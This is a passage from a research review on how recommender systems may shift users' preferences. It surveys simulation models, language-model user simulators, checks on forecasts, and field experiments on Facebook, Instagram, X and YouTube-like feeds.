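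These rules also change what the random baseline means. Dean and Morgenstern report a result by Hązła and colleagues that, under biased assimilation, even content chosen uniformly at random eventually polarizes a population. Random content can therefore shift preferences, although the result assumes everyone sees the same item at each step and so doesn't carry over directly to a feed that lets each user choose. In Curmei and colleagues' simulations of mere exposure, random content instead leaves people's preferences weak, close to zero. Every item would then have almost no value under the user's natural preferences, and the natural-shift term would barely affect the penalized objective.

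*Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) found that a society can reach consensus, persistent disagreement or polarization depending on how biased its members are. A learned model that captured the form of this bias but misjudged its strength could therefore predict the wrong outcome.

Curmei and colleagues want designers to start from effects that psychologists have measured. In one experiment they cite, each extra exposure to a product image of a particular shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the experimenters drew attention to its unfamiliarity. In another, enjoyment ratings of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. A feed could easily produce both effects at once, and a log of clicks would show only their combined result.

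They criticize the 2022 paper for not discussing whether its theory of chosen preferences applies to recommender systems. Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers. They also object to a model from Facebook in which even a slight drift toward liked items makes tastes grow stronger without limit. Unlimited interest in one kind of content is implausible, and a simulation that produces it has probably left something out. Their own models have weaknesses too. In one, users learn from pleasant and unpleasant surprises and swing between enthusiasm and boredom, a pattern the researchers did not find in the psychological literature. They did not test any of their models on data from a real recommender.

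The simulations do expose a problem with judging recommenders by engagement and variety. One simulated recommender shows only items in the direction the user's tastes are already moving. When users' tastes are fixed, it does worse than a standard recommender. When tastes shift through mere exposure, it gets more engagement and shows more varied content, because it keeps moving users' tastes around the space of possible tastes. A platform that used variety as evidence of a healthy feed would reward this behavior.

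People may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less often once their opinions have moved too far from where they started. Suppose someone's original opinion is 0, the feed always recommends content at 1, and each new opinion is a quarter the original one, a quarter the latest one and half the recommendation. If they click on everything, their opinion settles at 0.67. If they stop clicking, it moves halfway back to 0 at each step. In this model, falling engagement can be a sign of unwanted influence, but under a fixed choice model it would look like a change in taste.

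The content can change as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie et al., 2026) studies a generative model that retrains on the outputs people pick, while people's tastes drift toward what it generates. If the model trains on nothing else, an item with a large enough initial advantage can displace all the others. Mixing in enough outside data leads to a single stable outcome, whatever the starting point. A forecast that assumes a fixed set of items would leave out this feedback loop, which matters more as generated posts and videos fill feeds.

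### Users who steer their feeds

People can also use their choices to influence what the recommender shows them later. Someone may skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want many more like it. The choice model would treat the skip as evidence of a weak preference.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user as having a considered side, which decides whether to start watching, and an impulsive side, which decides how long to continue. The recommender chooses videos to maximize watching time. Suppose a tempting video holds the user for ten minutes on average and a useful one for four, but the user gets more out of the useful one. If the user always accepts both, the recommender shows the tempting video. To get the useful one instead, the user has to keep accepting it every time but accept the tempting one less than 40 percent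 of the time, which means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Users with less foresight end up serving the recommender's objective. The foresight needed can be considerable, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce it.

A user's strategy depends on the recommender, which makes it harder to forecast behavior under a new one. If the new recommender stops reacting to every click, people have less reason to skip tempting videos and may start watching them. The model would predict that they keep skipping, or treat the change in behavior as a change in taste. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. A pattern of behavior observed under one policy may not hold under another.

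The conflict between impulse and considered preference also makes it harder to say what the model is forecasting. In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The same person may want to hear the singer in the evening. A model that doesn't know whether the person is at work could mistake the change in situation for a preference shift, and the long listening times would make the singer look like the better choice all day.

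### Language models as simulated users

Many researchers now use language models to simulate users. A language model can respond to the text of a post, generate an explanation for its choice, and draw on general knowledge about people that no platform's logs contain. Recent tests show that this makes simulated users more flexible, but they do not yet reliably predict how preferences change.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, tested two simulators that give the model a description of a user's tastes and a separate activity level, which is meant to affect only how long the user browses. In one simulator, Agent4Rec, raising activity from low to high increased average satisfaction with film recommendations from 3.18 to 7.44. Even when nine of every ten recommendations were poor matches, highly active simulated users gave an average score of 6.51,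 about twice what inactive ones gave to much better lists. Among real users of the film-rating site MovieLens, by contrast, more active people tend to give lower ratings. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by making the simulator compare each page with the user's past interests before deciding whether to continue.

Simulated users also imitate specific individuals poorly. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's answers and those of language models given detailed information about them. The models' answers were only modestly more accurate with this information than without it. An earlier study cited in the paper did better using two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people. Its simulations predicted those people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people repeated their own. Few platforms could interview their users for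 two hours, but most have long records of user behavior. *Mirroring Users* (2025) reports that fine-tuning simulators on such feedback brings them significantly closer to real preferences.

The most relevant evidence for a platform comes from past experiments. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) built ContextSim, a simulator that gives each simulated user a daily schedule with places, moods and budgets. They compared it with 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform, starting each simulated user with only the information available before the experiment. Its predictions of how many pages people would visit correlated better with the real results than those of the other simulators they tested. On films, however, the simulated users recognized 79 percent of the items their real counterparts had chosen when those items made up half of a list, but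 only 38 percent when they made up a tenth. A simulator can also predict page visits well without correctly modeling how a feed changes people's tastes.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared the topics that real and synthetic users engaged with on consecutive days. On a scale where 0 means the same set of topics and 1 means no overlap, real users averaged 0.63 and synthetic users 0.17. The synthetic users came from a separate dataset and were not copies of the real ones, so part of the gap may reflect different activities. The measure also mixes changing tastes with ordinary variety, since someone with ten steady interests may follow different ones each day. Still, the gap is large enough to raise doubt that synthetic users change their interests at a realistic rate.

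Researchers who simulate users with language models still have to write rules for how preferences change. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a permanent profile based on real history, a second profile that changes during the simulation and a memory of the most recent rounds. These choices affect how quickly the user's preferences drift and how much of the old taste remains. If interests narrow in such a simulation, the memory design may be the cause.

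### Checks before relying on a forecast

A platform that has used several recommenders can test its user model by training it on the logs from all but one, forecasting how the one left out affected its users' behavior, and comparing the forecast with the record. This is much closer to the intended use than testing on new users of the same recommenders. The recommender left out should differ substantially from the rest, or the test will be too easy, as predicting the random baseline was in 2022.

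The comparison between predicted and actual choices should cover many steps, because a model can predict the next click well but become inaccurate over a month. It should also include a baseline model that assumes preferences never change. If the user model doesn't predict later choices better than this baseline, there is no evidence that it has learned how preferences change. If the platform ran a randomized experiment, the designer can also check the predicted difference between the two groups against the actual one. That way, an event that affects both groups equally, such as a World Cup, isn't counted as an effect of the recommender.

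A designer could use simulations to test whether the model detects the harm that each rule in the table above produces, which can't be tested with real logs. The designer would generate users who follow each rule, then train the model on their slates and choices. These users should include some who steer their feeds and some whose choices don't fit the assumed choice model. The test would need little computing power, since the original experiments ran on a laptop, and the designer could use a failure under a plausible rule to decide what additional data to collect.

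The new recommender also needs testing separately from the user model. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) use deliberately simple users because they consider realistic ones at least as hard to build as good recommenders. One always accepts the top recommendation, another picks at random, and others have a strong attraction or aversion to one kind of content. If a simulated user with no tastes is shown only extreme videos, the recommender is pushing users toward them. Yao and colleagues applied this method to a large production system and a film recommender to study how they favored popular items. These tests can reveal rare bad experiences that an average would hide, but they don't show how many real people would have them.

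Finally, the designer can vary the assumptions that can't be checked against the data. If the new recommender looks safe under one plausible choice model but harmful under another, the forecast doesn't show that it is safe.

### What a guarantee would have to assume

Passing these checks would justify more confidence, but a formal guarantee about preference shifts would require much stronger conditions:

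- The logs cover every sequence of slates that the new recommender is likely to produce, or the designer knows how to extrapolate to the missing ones.
- Nothing outside the logs affected both what the old recommenders showed and how people changed.
- The choice model is correct and stays correct under the new recommender, which rules out users who change their strategy.
- Choices contain enough information to identify preferences, including those that people would have had on the safe course.
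- People will change in the future as they did in the logs, and the available content won't change in ways the model doesn't represent.
- One user's feed doesn't affect another user, or the model includes that effect.

Even then, the designer would need a value for ε. The most direct way to measure the error in predicted choices is to test the new recommender on real people, which the forecast was supposed to make unnecessary. A small trial is a reasonable compromise. With 10,000 users, a platform can measure how often people choose a given kind of item to within about one percentage point, and it can stop the trial if the forecast is already wrong after a few days. The platform would need a longer trial to detect slow shifts, and evidence beyond clicks to measure preferences.

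## What experiments and data on real users show

Researchers have run large experiments to find out what recommendations do to real people. The results can concern any of four things:

- *Exposure* is what someone sees. A new feed shows the viewer from the cooking example more politics.
- *Behavior* is what they do with it. The viewer watches more politics.
- *Stated attitudes* are what they say in a survey. The viewer reports liking politics more, or liking a party less.
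- *Underlying taste* is what they would choose from the same slate as before. Offered equal shares of cooking and politics, the viewer now picks politics more often.

People's choices can change without a change in their tastes, because they choose more political content when it fills more of the slate. They may also click strategically. *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) reports that users understand recommenders well enough to predict how the recommenders will react.

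The discussion under *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* outlines a more direct test of taste. One group uses a recommender and another doesn't. Both groups then enter the same environment, and researchers check whether the first has become more predictable. If each person made one choice from a balanced slate, the test would need about 1,600 people per group to detect a fall in cooking choices from 55 to 50 percent. Even this test can't distinguish a new taste from new information, a limitation acknowledged in the discussion.

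The large experiments on feeds did not include such a test. Their questions were mostly about political attitudes, which are only a rough guide to the preferences that drive someone's choices.

Some studies measure only exposure. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 audits with fake accounts seeded with Democratic or Republican videos. Over 27 weeks they collected more than 280,000 recommendations and found that the partisan mix differed systematically between the two kinds of account. No real person watched those feeds, so the audits provide no evidence about attitudes or tastes.

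### Ratings that follow the prediction

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether seeing a predicted rating affects the ratings people give. In the first two, people saw a rating that the system had supposedly predicted for them, watched a television program and rated it immediately afterward. The third used jokes. The researchers had manipulated the predictions, and people's ratings moved toward them, roughly in proportion to the manipulation. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

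Someone who gives a program four stars instead of three after seeing a high prediction may have enjoyed it more because of the prediction. Or the prediction may have changed only how they used the rating scale. An immediate rating can't show which of these happened or whether the effect lasts.

Either way, the rating goes back into the system as evidence of the person's taste, so the recommender partly learns from its own predictions. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later looked for ways to display ratings that would reduce this bias.

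### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics and Meta researchers changed the feeds of consenting American users around the 2020 presidential election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. They moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics further down the treated group's feeds. These posts made up 36.2 percent of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the control group.

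The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party's supporters relative to one's own. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, where an increase of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

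Treated users engaged less with like-minded posts in total, but more often with each one they saw. The choice model would predict this pattern even with constant tastes, so the higher rate per post need not reflect a growing appetite for like-minded content. Suppose a user is twice as likely to choose a given like-minded post as any other post, and makes the same number of choices whether treated or not. The drop in exposure would then reduce their like-minded choices by 24 percent but raise the rate per post by 13 percent, because each like-minded post would compete with fewer others like it.

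In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a reverse-chronological feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge did not change significantly, and neither did their polarization on issues or toward the other party.

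These null results are good evidence against large, rapid effects on American voters in an election season, when many had already made up their minds, but they don't rule out small effects. Both experiments also removed or weakened something users had been exposed to for years, so they tested whether changing the feed would undo its past influence, not whether the feed had influenced people in the first place.

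### Slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations. They recruited 8,883 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Balanced lists had two videos on each side of the issue, while slanted lists had three on the side of the video just watched and one on the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

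The slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points compared with balanced lists, and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. If everyone had clicked at random, the slant would have moved these shares by about 12 points, so the difference in supply is enough to account for both changes.

Policy attitudes hardly changed in the experiments. On a scale from 0 to 1, most estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

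The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that recommendations radicalize people by becoming steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference. Moderates did respond to whether the videos were liberal or conservative, which suggests that the survey could detect some persuasion.

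Liu and colleagues surveyed people immediately after the session or, in the fourth experiment, during it. They say their results can't rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group.

### Reranking political posts

An experiment can change how hostile the political posts people see are, rather than which side they come from. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) did this on X with a browser extension. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension treated a post with at least four of them as hostile.

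The experiment lasted ten days, with three days of normal use followed by seven of reranking, and 1,256 people completed it. In one trial, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed, reducing exposure by 91 percent. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics. Participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100 degrees:

| Change in warmth toward the other party | While using the feed | The day after |
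|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +3.2 | +2.1 |
| More hostile posts | −2.6 | −2.5 |

Each figure is relative to that trial's control group. All four are statistically significant, but the day-after estimates are imprecise. For example, the true gain from seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees.

Participants in the first trial also felt less angry and sad while using the feed, but the later survey found no significant effect on emotions. That survey asked how often people had felt each emotion over the past week, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that momentary reactions can be poor predictors of lasting change. The same caution applies to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which measured readers' reactions to particular tweets. Tweets from Twitter's engagement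 ranking left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents than chronological tweets did.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a later and much longer experiment, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Its 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that reordered, replaced or added posts. For example, one ranking promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion and demoted insults and outrage, while another inserted news from credible sources.

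Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

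The polarization result is somewhat uncertain because the experiment had ten preregistered main outcomes, three of which showed significant effects. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level. But the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, and the earlier experiment on X also found that changing the ranking could make people warmer toward the other party.

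This result is also compatible with the null results from 2020, because an effect of 0.027 is less than a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

The rankings changed active time only slightly. It fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In most of these experiments, the researchers designed the alternative feed themselves. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) instead tested the platform's own algorithm, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of both switching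 the algorithm on and switching it off.

Switching on the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Party identification and affective polarization did not change.

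Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect on opinions. A full reversal would have changed the index by about −0.12, but the index changed by 0.017 (95 percent confidence interval roughly −0.03 to 0.06).

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. They then kept following those accounts. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

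Part of the lasting change may therefore be in the user's account rather than in the user's opinions or tastes. In the tampering diagram, the list of followed accounts belongs to the recorded state S, while opinions and tastes belong to the hidden variable θ. Researchers who attributed all the later conservative clicks to a new taste would expect them to continue after the user cleared the list. If they ignored the list, they would expect the old feed to return as soon as the platform switched the algorithm off.

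Another explanation for the asymmetry is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently. They were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues still found it after adjusting for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

If the effect persists, a platform could easily miss it. If the platform moved existing users to a chronological feed as an experiment, it would find almost no political change and might conclude that its algorithm had no influence. Carroll and colleagues estimate counterfactual preferences to avoid this kind of mistake.

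X's algorithm may simply promote whatever attracts clicks now. The experiment doesn't show that it learned to change people's opinions because it gained from doing so. In the 2021 forum discussion, one commenter suggested checking whether training would select the same model if extreme content did not make people more predictable. That test is close to Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition of exploiting user tampering, and none of these experiments runs it.

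### Scores computed from real records

Nobody appears to have tested Carroll and colleagues' penalty on real users. Some researchers have tried to measure preference shifts from existing data, which is cheaper than running an experiment but requires more assumptions.

In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) ask how much of a recommender's improvement comes from understanding users better and how much from getting them to choose things they didn't originally favor. Their benchmark estimates users' initial preferences, collects training data, lets each trained algorithm interact with users, and then scores the users' choices against their initial preferences. They found that algorithms with high click rates didn't necessarily understand those preferences better.

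The benchmark was applied to both synthetic and real datasets. Real records can supply users' past choices and a basis for estimating their initial preferences. They don't include responses to recommendations that were never made, so a simulated user has to provide those. The resulting score measures how an algorithm affects simulated users based partly on real records.

The score counts even a welcome new interest against the recommender, as the penalty does when its baseline is the user's initial preferences. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing algorithms than for deciding whether a particular shift was bad.

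*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) applies a measure called Barrier-to-Exit to two decades of Amazon book ratings. The measure is meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for users to change their preferences. Among users whose preferences had changed by this measure, the barrier rose over time.

But the ratings show what people reviewed, not what Amazon recommended. Amazon's catalog and customers also changed enormously over the period. Without data on those recommendations or a comparison group, we can't confidently attribute the trend to the recommender.

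A third approach combines a model with a live test. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues used theory and simulations to study how users' interests can narrow toward what a system recommends. They then tried a remedy on a large video recommender and found that reducing exposure to potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2 percent. The live test is good evidence about engagement, but it doesn't show that anyone's interests had narrowed or that the remedy broadened them.

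### What a learned preference model could use

In the field experiments, unlike in ordinary logs, researchers assigned exposure at random. When a user model is trained on such data, its estimate of the slates' effect is less likely to include the effect of an outside event, such as a World Cup.

Repeated surveys would add evidence collected outside the recommender. A user model could treat each answer as another observation of the hidden state, alongside the person's choices. If someone's clicks became more political while their stated interests stayed the same, that would be some reason to attribute the change to the slates. Survey answers need their own model, since the 2013 experiments show that what the system displays can influence them too.

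The prosocial ranking experiment comes closest to providing the data this would require. Stray and colleagues surveyed participants in three waves and recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million actions such as likes and shares. A researcher could use these records for the held-out test described earlier by training a user model on the control group and four of the rankings, then predicting the effects of the fifth ranking.

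That would be a demanding test for behavior but a weak one for attitudes. Each ranking had about 1,400 participants, so the standard error of a simple comparison with the control group would be at least 0.03 standard deviations, about as large as the effects on attitudes. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would help, but it would still be hard to distinguish a model that predicted the right effect from one that predicted no effect.

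None of the field experiments gave people an entirely random feed, so they also don't directly measure Carroll and colleagues' natural preference shift. A chronological feed is the nearest substitute. Its order doesn't respond to clicks, but its contents depend on whom people follow, and the X experiment shows that an algorithm can change whom they follow.

The most useful addition for the penalty would be for the platform to show everyone in an experiment the same balanced slate at several dates, whatever their usual feed, and record what they choose. These choices would distinguish a change in people's tastes from a change in what they are shown much better than ordinary clicks do.

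### Why short studies can't settle slow drift

Almost all of these experiments measured attitudes during the exposure or immediately after it. Piccardi and colleagues waited a day before measuring them. Stray and colleagues ran their rankings for six months and found that the effect was present after months of exposure, but their last survey came before the treatment ended, so it can't show whether the effect would have lasted afterward. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect persists because turning off the algorithm did not reverse it, but they did not later survey people who had tried the algorithm and gone back.

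Similar short-run effects can lead to very different long-run ones. Suppose a feed shifts an attitude by 0.002 standard deviations a week in two populations. In one the shifts are permanent, while in the other a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each week.

| Weeks of exposure | Permanent shifts | Fading shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 26 | 0.052 | 0.019 |
| 260 | 0.520 | 0.020 |

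After five years, the first population has moved by half a standard deviation and the second has barely moved. After seven weeks, they differ by less than 0.004 standard deviations, so an experiment with a single survey at that point would need more than a million people in each group to tell them apart.

Tracking people after the exposure ends is more practical. Suppose an experiment produces a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, as switching on X's algorithm did, and everyone then returns to their old feed. Seven weeks later, a permanent shift would still be 0.12, while a shift that faded by a tenth each week would be down to 0.06. About 4,000 people per group would be enough to tell these apart. If the shift persisted, researchers would still need to check whether people were still following the accounts they had followed during the experiment.

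Even a very long experiment would miss some effects if it changed only a few thousand people's feeds. Stray and colleagues point out that creators may post different things when a platform changes its ranking for everyone, and that users affect one another through what they like and share. In a small experiment, creators keep posting for the old ranking, and most of a participant's friends still see feeds ranked the old way.
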